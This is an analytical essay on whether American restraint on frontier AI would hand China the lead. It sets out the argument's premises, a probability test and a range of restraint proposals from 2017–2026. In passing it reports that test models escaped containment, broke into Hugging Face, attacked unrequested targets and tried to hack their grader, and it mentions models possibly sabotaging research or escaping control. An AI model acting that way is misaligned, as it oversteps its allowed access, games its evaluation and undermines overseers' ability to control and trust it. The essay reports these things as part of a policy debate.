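# The argument that US restraint on AI would hand China the lead: its premises and which of them carry the weight

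## What is the argument that American restraint would hand China the lead?

Since about 2017, American executives, politicians and writers have answered proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by warning that if the United States holds back its own development, Chinese developers will carry on and overtake it. They have used this argument against proposals ranging from safety tests for a few large models to a complete halt. "Restraint" here means any deliberate American limit on the development of the most capable AI, whether a reporting rule or a ban.

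The strongest form of the argument is roughly as follows. The US is ahead of China in AI, but not by enough to stand still. China will not stop just because the US does. The most capable AI brings military and economic power, so it matters a great deal who has it first. If the US holds back, the technology's dangers will still reach the world, somewhat later and from a government that does not answer to voters. Restraint would therefore lose the US its lead while adding very little safety, so even someone badly frightened of AI should oppose it.

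The journalist Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets out a four-step version of the argument that often comes up in conversations about AI safety. America ought to slow down before it builds something that people cannot control, but it cannot do so unless China does too, and China will not, so America cannot. Politicians tend to leave out the first step. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that a moratorium was out of the question because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Good evidence that China would slow down ought to change the conclusion of someone who accepts Thompson's version, but someone whose main concern is keeping America's edge would still need persuading that the danger is worth slowing down for.

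### Terms used in the dispute

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Reaching it takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. American companies develop the best of these chips. US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the Biden administration greatly expanded these controls in October 2022.

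Developers can partly get around the shortage through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets them copy some of the stronger model's abilities without having to discover them again. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories and favors tighter controls.

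Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Both supporters and opponents of restraint appeal to it. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a country that starts a few months ahead might end up much further ahead, which makes any delay look risky. The same process might also move too fast for people to correct the systems it produces. Researchers call that outcome loss of control, and it is the main reason some of them want to slow down.

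People commonly measure the lead in two ways, which can give different results. One is the number of months Chinese models take to match what American models could already do. The other is the ratio between the two countries' compute.

### From a warning about regulation to a national project

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By 2021, a federal commission on AI and national security led by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was warning that the US was not prepared and calling for more research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt claimed the same year that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." A 2023 article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey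 Ding, which Mateusz quotes in an analysis of the case for racing written at the research group Convergence Analysis, includes both that remark and a similar one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one peril of regulation was slowing American industry in such a way that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". His warning is about rules that slow the industry too much, so it leaves room for rules that do not.

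Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. A common reply was that China would keep going. A Microsoft executive told a Vox reporter that Chinese institutions would not slow down just because Americans did, and compared the situation to competition with Russia in the Cold War. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, a newsletter essay from that spring, quotes the executive and makes two objections. The first is that China had just issued AI rules stricter than anything under discussion in Washington, which did not fit the picture of a reckless rival. The second is that the United States would also lose if AI threw it into disorder while China stayed stable, so rivalry with China is itself a reason for caution. The essay partly withdraws the first objection, since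 China could impose strict rules on the public while working intensely on AI in government laboratories. The second is harder to answer, because someone can share the aim of beating China and still doubt that speed helps.

Until 2024, people mostly used the argument to oppose slowing AI development. That year, they began using it to call for faster development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay "Situational Awareness" that AI would bring a "decisive economic and military advantage" and that the US needed a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to gain that advantage before China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" that a coalition of democracies should scale up quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. Then the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,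 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. As Mateusz notes, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

Amodei also made a more careful version of the argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, he reasoned that a US two years ahead could use perhaps six months of that time to make its systems safe. If the two countries were level, the US would have to worry about unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination at once, and would have no good options. Export controls could help create a lead. On this view, the fear of China supports restraint at home as long as China stays far enough behind. Schmidt and Altman had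 described a direct trade-off between safety rules and the lead, whereas Amodei's argument depends on how long the lead is and how much of it a pause would use up.

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the Biden order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". New Chinese models have since prompted the same reaction. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Swanson (2026) argued that two powerful open models from China should jolt Americans out of "fashionable AI fears", and contrasted the models with the thousands of AI bills before state legislatures.

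### The exchange of September 2026

In September 2026, after weeks of growing concern, the heads of the leading American companies began asking to go slower. OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code, as AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026) recounts. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. The other reason was recursive self-improvement, which Amodei said had begun across the industry and had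 sped up progress drastically since the summer.

The proposal, called "pacing", was to run frontier research below its maximum speed while still training and deploying models. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night the heads of OpenAI (Altman), xAI (Elon Musk) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

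Amodei anticipated the China objection, arguing in the essay that a coordinated slowdown could gain time without giving up the American lead. He paired the plan with calls for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. This is the same budget discussed in the ChinaTalk interview. He nonetheless told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, a remark Qi (2026) cites from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

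Johnson replied on CNN the next day that Congress must not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and had written that pacing does not mean halting training, so Johnson gave a good answer to a stronger proposal than Amodei's. Two days later Johnson added that companies could regulate themselves, and that if they wanted to slow down, they should. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because a slower American pace gives Chinese laboratories the same opening whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it. His position is consistent if voluntary slowing would be milder or easier to reverse than a law, or if no company would actually slow down, but Reuters quotes no such reasoning.

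President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's (2026) paraphrase in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the case for months. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his view in June. His strongest words came a few days before Amodei's essay, so they were not a reply to it. At an event held by the news site Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). That wording implies that the US could never regain a lost lead, which is a much larger claim than that losing it would hurt.

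Bessent, one of the argument's most forceful users, has not treated it as ruling out every limit. Later in September he told the companies that government would not shield them from liability for what they build, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). In October the administration was preparing to offer Beijing a channel for AI emergencies, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Bessent therefore accepts legal liability at home and some cooperation with China, but not letting the US fall behind.

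Bessent also urged Congress to support more American open-source AI. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports this alongside Bessent's complaint that Chinese firms distill closed American models. Releasing open models makes little sense as a way to keep abilities out of Chinese hands, since anyone can download them. It makes more sense if winning means that the rest of the world builds on American models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a column for the British site UnHerd, argues that a country can win either by supplying the open model that everyone else uses or by being first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan endangers both aims, and considers China already ahead on the first, with three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model family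 Qwen. But download counts measure adoption and are weak evidence about who is closer to the frontier. A slowdown at the frontier also need not stop American companies from giving away older models.

### The charge of interested motives

Critics have long suspected that the argument spread because it was useful to the industry. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has assembled the fullest case for this. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty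 times and tied every request to it, including looser copyright rules for training data, though national security is unlikely to require everything one company wants.

This is good evidence that companies used the argument when it suited them, but poor evidence that they invented it or did not believe it. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere. R. David Edelman makes a milder charge in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). He says that talk of a race in the US looks more like a rationalization of policy after the fact, while in China a real political and economic imperative lies behind it.

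By September, several AI companies were asking for limits and elected officials were refusing them, which does not fit the simplest version of the charge, that companies talk up China to escape regulation. The companies were soon accused of asking for limits out of self-interest instead. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and allies dismissed the calls to slow down as overblown or self-serving. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American firms want everyone else to slow down while they continue. Global Times has its own interest in that reading. Transformer may have one too, though less obviously, since it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that once gave OpenAI $30 million.

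Self-interest does not refute a position, and almost every position in this dispute has advocates who stand to gain from it. Zuckerberg could have been protecting Facebook and still have been right about Chinese competitors. Whether American restraint would hand China the lead depends on matters that do not change with the speaker, such as how many chips China has and what its laboratories would do if American ones slowed down.

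Motive does matter when listeners have to take a speaker's word. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, recounts that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Outsiders can hardly check a claim about a secret program, and a request for money is a good reason to want proof. By contrast, people with no stake in the answer can measure chip shipments and the test scores of published models.

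## Which separate claims does the argument join, and how do they combine?

Chip shipments and test scores can help to show how far ahead the US is. They are much less use for working out what China would do with an American slowdown, or how bad the result would be, and the argument needs claims about both. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Cost: restraint would remove a meaningful part of the American lead.
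2. Uptake: China would keep advancing and take the lead that the US gave up.
3. Decisiveness: a lead in AI gives its holder decisive power over others.
4. Comparison: Chinese leadership would be worse than the risks added by racing.

Conclusion: the US should not restrain its AI development.

The premises of cost, uptake and decisiveness form a chain from an American decision to Chinese power. The comparison premise holds that this outcome would be worse than the danger of not slowing down. Someone could accept the whole chain and still favor restraint because they fear uncontrolled AI more than Chinese power. Restraint could also appeal to someone who regards China's government as a menace but doubts that a lead of a few months decides anything.

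Few speakers state all four premises. Speaker Johnson's warning that China would "overlap" the US covered the cost and uptake premises but didn't explain why that would be so bad. Amodei's September essay said a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and would be able to dominate democracies militarily even if they escaped those risks. Bauschard (2026) quotes this passage in *The Race to What?*, calls it an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating, and asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how an edge in models becomes military domination.

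The argument can fail even if each premise sounds true, because "lead" can mean different things in different premises. One country might have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories and vehicles. If "lead" means months of model capability in the premise that restraint would give China the lead, but an army of drones in the premise that the lead would be decisive, the two premises cannot be combined.

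### Three premises left unspoken

Even with "lead" used consistently, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that the US would be slowing down alone, that it has no way to protect its lead with fewer drawbacks, and that it would keep control of what it builds.

Many advocates of slowing down reject the assumption that the US would act alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and that even the campaign group PauseAI primarily asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib use a footrace to explain why a mutual pause changes the reasoning. Two people run ten miles, and the winner collects $50 million while the loser dies. A runner with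 a 9.5-mile head start should probably run, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to cancel the race if they can. On this reasoning, a shrinking lead makes an agreement more attractive, although many Americans took DeepSeek's success as a reason to race harder.

The weakest part of the analogy is its assumption that each runner can see whether the other has stopped. A supporter of the China argument can reply that Beijing would sign a treaty and then carry on in secret. This reply extends the uptake premise to treaties, and it needs its own evidence, because Chinese developers might well ignore an American pause but keep to an agreement that inspectors could check.

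The US may also have safer ways to protect its lead than developing AI at full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research group Forethought, argues that nobody can rely on the American lead while China might steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copy the methods behind them. Slowing down would give American laboratories time to improve their security. Anthropic likewise describes the present task as largely to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. A supporter of the argument against restraint could answer that the US should improve security and tighten chip controls anyway, and would then be further ahead without restraint than with it. That is true, but if other measures can keep China safely behind, the last few months of lead add little protection and may add a good deal of danger.

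The argument assumes that a country can control the AI that gives it the lead, because the lead is no use to it otherwise. This assumption is the easiest to overlook. Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI might escape human control and then, when the subject is China, treating the same systems as obedient tools of governments. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who mentioned the risk of Chinese accidents in the passage Bauschard quotes and wrote the essay to propose ways of keeping control. The criticism applies better to politicians who talk about winning and never mention the danger. Some people think advanced AI will be very hard for anyone to control. According to *China won't win the AI race*, an online discussion of these views, they see racing as only a competition for "the privilege of killing everyone".

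### Two other ways of dividing the argument

Mateusz splits the case for racing into four theses. All of them depend on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers such an advantage. The beneficial US hegemony thesis is that it would be good for the US to gain this advantage first, other things being equal. The practical thesis is that the US can gain it first in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment. The race optimality thesis is that trying to do so is America's best way to make its values prevail, even if rivals respond by racing too or by attacking.

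Mateusz complains that people usually debate race optimality and take the rest for granted. He most doubts the practical thesis. If it is false, a race might leave both countries in something like the nuclear standoff, each more dangerous than before and neither able to prevail. Or the US might pull well ahead, but not far enough to impose its will. It would then have little time before China caught up, and no obvious way to use its advantage except an attack it would probably be unwilling to launch. He concludes that anyone who finds it plausible that the thesis is false should probably reject racing too.

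This is a good argument against a crash program to build a world-dominating AI, but it is less effective against ordinary opposition to restraint. The theses are about what the US could win by racing, while the China argument is mostly about what it could lose by slowing down. An official may think world domination is a fantasy and still want American companies to stay ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of racing also published by Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Futerman (2024) recognize that the dominant view in American politics is a wish to keep a general technological advantage, which they say need not involve a race to superintelligence.

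The other list comes from an online exchange about whether a unilateral American pause would be a bad idea. One participant claimed that anyone who thinks it would be must believe four things: that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is basically easy; that frontier developers outside the US are not interested in safety; that those developers will quickly catch up; and that they are very unlikely to slow down if American developers do. The participant thought only the claim about catching up was more or less true, and so considered it very improbable that all four were. The person who had called a unilateral pause a bad idea denied that this view requires all four.

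That denial seems right. Someone could think alignment is very hard and still oppose an American pause, if they expected Chinese developers to be even more careless about it. They could also object to the Chinese government having so much power, even if they believed that Chinese developers care about safety. The list also leaves out decisiveness, without which it hardly matters who catches up.

| Premise | Mateusz's theses | The four beliefs about a pause |
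|---|---|---|
| Cost | No counterpart | Foreign developers will quickly catch up |
| Uptake | Partly in race optimality, which allows for China's reaction to a race | Foreign developers are very unlikely to slow down too |
| Decisiveness | Theoretical and practical theses | No counterpart |
| Comparison | Beneficial hegemony and race optimality | Alignment is easy; foreign developers are not interested in safety |

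Mateusz's theses include no estimate of how much the US would lose through restraint, so they give no basis for distinguishing a reporting rule from a ban. The four beliefs are about a pause and don't cover how the effects of a milder measure would differ.

### A test for the argument

To find out how strong the premises need to be, one can compare the harm that restraint might cause with the harm it might prevent. Five quantities are enough for a rough version:

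- g is the chance that restraint erases an American lead that would otherwise have held.
- u is the chance that China then takes the lead.
- d is the chance that this lead is decisive.
- H is the harm of a decisive Chinese lead, on a scale where the harm of losing control of AI is 1.
- r is the amount by which restraint cuts the risk of losing control.

Restraint leads to Chinese domination only if it erases the lead, China takes it and the lead proves decisive. Multiplying those three chances gives the probability of that outcome, and multiplying again by H gives the expected harm. On the other side is r, which needs no multiplier because the harm of losing control is 1. The argument against restraint succeeds if

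g × u × d × H > r

The definition of g excludes any lead that China would have wiped out anyway, for instance by stealing models, and any lead large enough to survive restraint. So g may be low when the American lead is very fragile or when it is enormous. Restraint does the most harm when the lead is narrow but would otherwise have lasted.

In one invented case, Congress considers a light rule, and g is 0.1, u and d are 0.5, and H is 0.3. The product is 0.0075, so the rule is worth having if it lowers the risk of losing control by more than three quarters of a percentage point. In another, Congress considers a long halt, and all four values are 0.8. The product is about 0.41, so the halt would have to cut the risk by more than 41 percentage points. If one estimates the starting risk at below 41 percent, no halt could do that. The second product is more than fifty times the first, although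 no value rose more than eightfold.

The argument can survive a weak premise. Suppose China would probably not take the lead during the long halt, so that u is only 0.1. The product is still about 0.05, which outweighs the benefit of any restraint that cuts the risk by less than five points. Showing that China is unlikely to take the lead therefore does not by itself refute the argument. Showing that every premise is more likely than not does not establish it either, since four values of 0.6 multiply to only 0.13.

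The participant who listed the four beliefs also built a rough model that fits this test. As the other person in the exchange summarized it, racing raises the chance that the US wins from 70 to 75 percent and lowers the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 25 percent. Restraint therefore lowers the chance of a US win by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of solving alignment by 25, so the argument fails by a wide margin even if a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control. But the other person objected that an indefinite unilateral pause would surely push the US's chance of winning below 70 percent. The model covers only going somewhat slower, so its result does not carry over to stopping.

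In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. They suppose that a government concerned above all with its own survival would count these outcomes as equally bad, which makes H equal to 1. That government goes ahead, because 20 percent is more than 10. Others would weigh the outcomes differently. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. If all of the 20 percent were Chinese dominance, restraint would be the better choice for anyone who put H below 0.5. This disagreement is largely about values, so evidence about chips or laboratories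 will not settle it.

### What the test leaves out

The most serious omission is accidents in China. To show how much they can matter, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries racing to superintelligence in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. If your country gets there first, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction and a 50 percent chance that your country shapes the world. If the rival gets there first, there is a 60 percent chance of extinction and a 40 percent chance that the rival shapes the world.

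If the US and China take those roles and China is certain to rush ahead, American restraint removes the 50 percent risk from American systems but allows a 40 percent chance of Chinese domination. Even with H at 1, the test favors restraint, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. But restraint has raised the chance of extinction from 50 to 60 percent. Subtracting from r whatever risk Chinese developers add corrects the test. Here that makes r negative, so the argument against restraint succeeds however small H is.

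The answer reverses if China would hold back too. Carlsmith supposes that the risk of extinction falls to 10 percent if neither country rushes, so an American rush would then raise it by 40 percentage points. Each country does best by doing what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by rushing whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman describe much the same situation as a trust dilemma, and think an agreement with reliable checks could resolve it. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that did not believe in the danger might rush regardless. What China's leaders believe about AI therefore affects both sides of the inequality.

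The argument also leaves out the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, that rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by hacking data centers or bombing chip factories. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American interests if it believed US companies were close to AGI. Restraint would then reduce the risk of war as well as the risk of losing control of AI. But if the US fell behind, it might be tempted to strike first for the same reason, so restraint could also raise the risk of war.

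Delayed benefits count against restraint. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, each year of delay leads to deaths it could have prevented. Carlsmith uses a yearly death rate of 0.75 percent and a chance of about 0.1 percent a year that something other than AI destroys civilization. Even if superintelligence removed both dangers entirely, a delay would be worthwhile if each year of it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom, counting only the interests of people already alive, finds that a slowdown of a few years at most is worthwhile. Delayed benefits are therefore a weak objection to a delay of a year or two, though a strong one to an open-ended ban.

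The test also leaves out timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. On this view r was close to zero in 2023 and is large today. Timing also matters to Amodei's idea of giving up part of a lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The inequality counts the lead that restraint uses up, but not that a lead lets a country slow down later without falling behind. A country that uses up its lead too early may have none left when its systems become most dangerous.

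### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. The value for d, for example, should be the chance that a lead is decisive given that the US has slowed down and China has overtaken it. People tend to estimate each premise separately and multiply the results, which can give a badly wrong answer when the premises depend on the same facts.

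Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be explosive or gradual. If it is explosive, g, u and d are all 0.9. If it is gradual, they are all 0.1. Each averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.125. The true chance that all three steps happen is about 0.365, nearly three times as high, because they tend to happen together. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* breaks the dispute into five dimensions, starting with how fast AI takes off. The speed of takeoff could plausibly affect every term in the inequality. A fast takeoff could raise r too, since Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would also make control harder.

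Conditions that make one premise more likely can also make another less likely. If Chinese laboratories advance mainly by distilling American models, a slowdown would let them close the gap, but they would then have nothing better to copy, so g would be high and u low. If they relied on their own discoveries and had little compute, g might be low but u higher, because a laboratory that did catch up could keep advancing. Averaging g and u separately across the two cases and then multiplying the averages would therefore overstate the danger.

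Splitting an argument into steps can itself also bias the result. Before the 2016 Republican primaries, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the nomination and gave Trump even odds at each, which comes to less than 2 percent. By the following spring Trump had passed four of them. Even odds on the remaining two would have given him 25 percent, while prediction markets gave him about 75. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that anyone who refuses to assign high probabilities to individual steps can drive the probability of almost anything towards zero. A critic could do this to the China argument by including the three unspoken premises in the multiplication. At 80 percent each, they would cut the figure for the long halt from 0.41 to 0.21.

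Carlsmith faced this complaint over the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which splits the case for an AI catastrophe into premises. He accepted that the complaint raised real questions. As a first step towards meeting it, he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, both as a case that the catastrophe will happen and as a case that it will not. But he also replied that an undivided claim can hide how many things have to be true at once. "China will win" is a good example, because it sounds like a single claim but contains several.

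The conclusion could also be true even if China's lead would not be decisive, because China might use a much smaller lead to win export markets or put pressure on its neighbors. The test gives no weight to that outcome, but one could include it by adding a second product with a higher probability and a smaller harm. With g and u at 0.8, a 60 percent chance of an ordinary advantage that is one twentieth as bad as losing control comes to about 0.02. A supporter who drops the claim that the lead would be decisive would therefore still have a case against any restraint that cut the risk of losing control by less than about two percentage points.

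## What kinds of restraint are being proposed?

In the invented cases above, a long halt did far more expected harm than a light rule. Real proposals also range widely, from paperwork to prohibition, so an objection that defeats one of them may barely touch another. This is their rough order from lightest to heaviest:

| Kind of restraint | What a developer would have to do | Effect on building better models |
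|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Almost none |
| Testing and embedded evaluators | Let outsiders examine its models and working practices | Little, unless the government can act on what they find |
| Approval before release | Obtain permission before offering a model to customers | Indirect, through lost sales |
| Waiting period | Keep each new model out of AI research for a set time | Slower research, done with older models |
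| Compute cap | Spend only a limited share of its compute on research | Much slower research |
| Temporary halt | Stop improving its models | No progress until the halt ends |
| Ban | Never build AI of a prohibited kind | No progress beyond the prohibited level |

The numbers in a proposal can matter more than the kind of restraint it calls for. For instance, a nine-month waiting period might slow a company more than a one-month halt.

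### Disclosure, testing and approval

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Laws like these seem unlikely to hand China the lead, since a company can comply with all of them while training its next model at full speed.

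In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further. Their letter, which the campaign group ARI (2026) published, does not ask for a halt, though one signatory, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a six-month stop in 2023. The groups describe their requests as a minimum, so some of them may still want a halt, but objections to a halt do not address the measures requested in the letter.

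Members of Congress have put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

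The SAFE AI draft goes beyond testing and would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of agents within six to twelve months. Legislation may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, warns that the White House may respond coldly.

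The MONITOR Act would largely put into law what the Trump administration already does. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration has been running what amounts to a secret licensing system. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open models are exempt. The administration has therefore restrained American models but not Chinese ones, even though its officials warn that restraint would help China. It could fairly reply that it has limited only releases, and that a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. The same is true of the MONITOR Act. Requiring approval before release threatens American sales and the worldwide use of American models more directly than it threatens the lead in capability.

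### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September essay on pacing proposed three steps, which differ in how many parties have to cooperate. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to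 check compliance.

By late November Amodei wanted a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for one:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
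5. The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

A mandatory waiting period between model generations would limit recursive self-improvement. It would lengthen each cycle and give people time to examine a new model before it is used to develop the next one. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

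These principles are much tougher than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. After that draft leaked in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Amodei, by contrast, says in his essay that the government should be able to block training and internal use as well as releases.

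Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily, but its waiting period is only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter figure to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

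The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the 14-day wait would matter more than the six-week delay. In the group's model, reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, delaying the training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The legal version would delay it by about two months, and would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and Lifland suspects that the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. Even so, the length of the delay a company announces may be a poor measure of how much it has slowed down.

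### Limits on research

The AI Futures Project has published more detailed plans of its own. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered the federal government four options. The first is to pause improvements to frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, until a rule that allows training to resume is ready. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.

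Under the second option, companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies could cheat by labeling ordinary research as safety research. To discourage this, they would have to publish the code and results of nearly everything they ran on the safety share, so a company that hid other work there would be funding research its competitors could use. Those competitors would include Chinese laboratories, which is a drawback for anyone worried about the American lead. The group would therefore require publication only of safety research if the US were acting alone, but would favor publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

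A third option is to let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. This is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It has more effect the faster AI improves, since a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid might accept the rule because they would expect it to hold companies back very little. The rule also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

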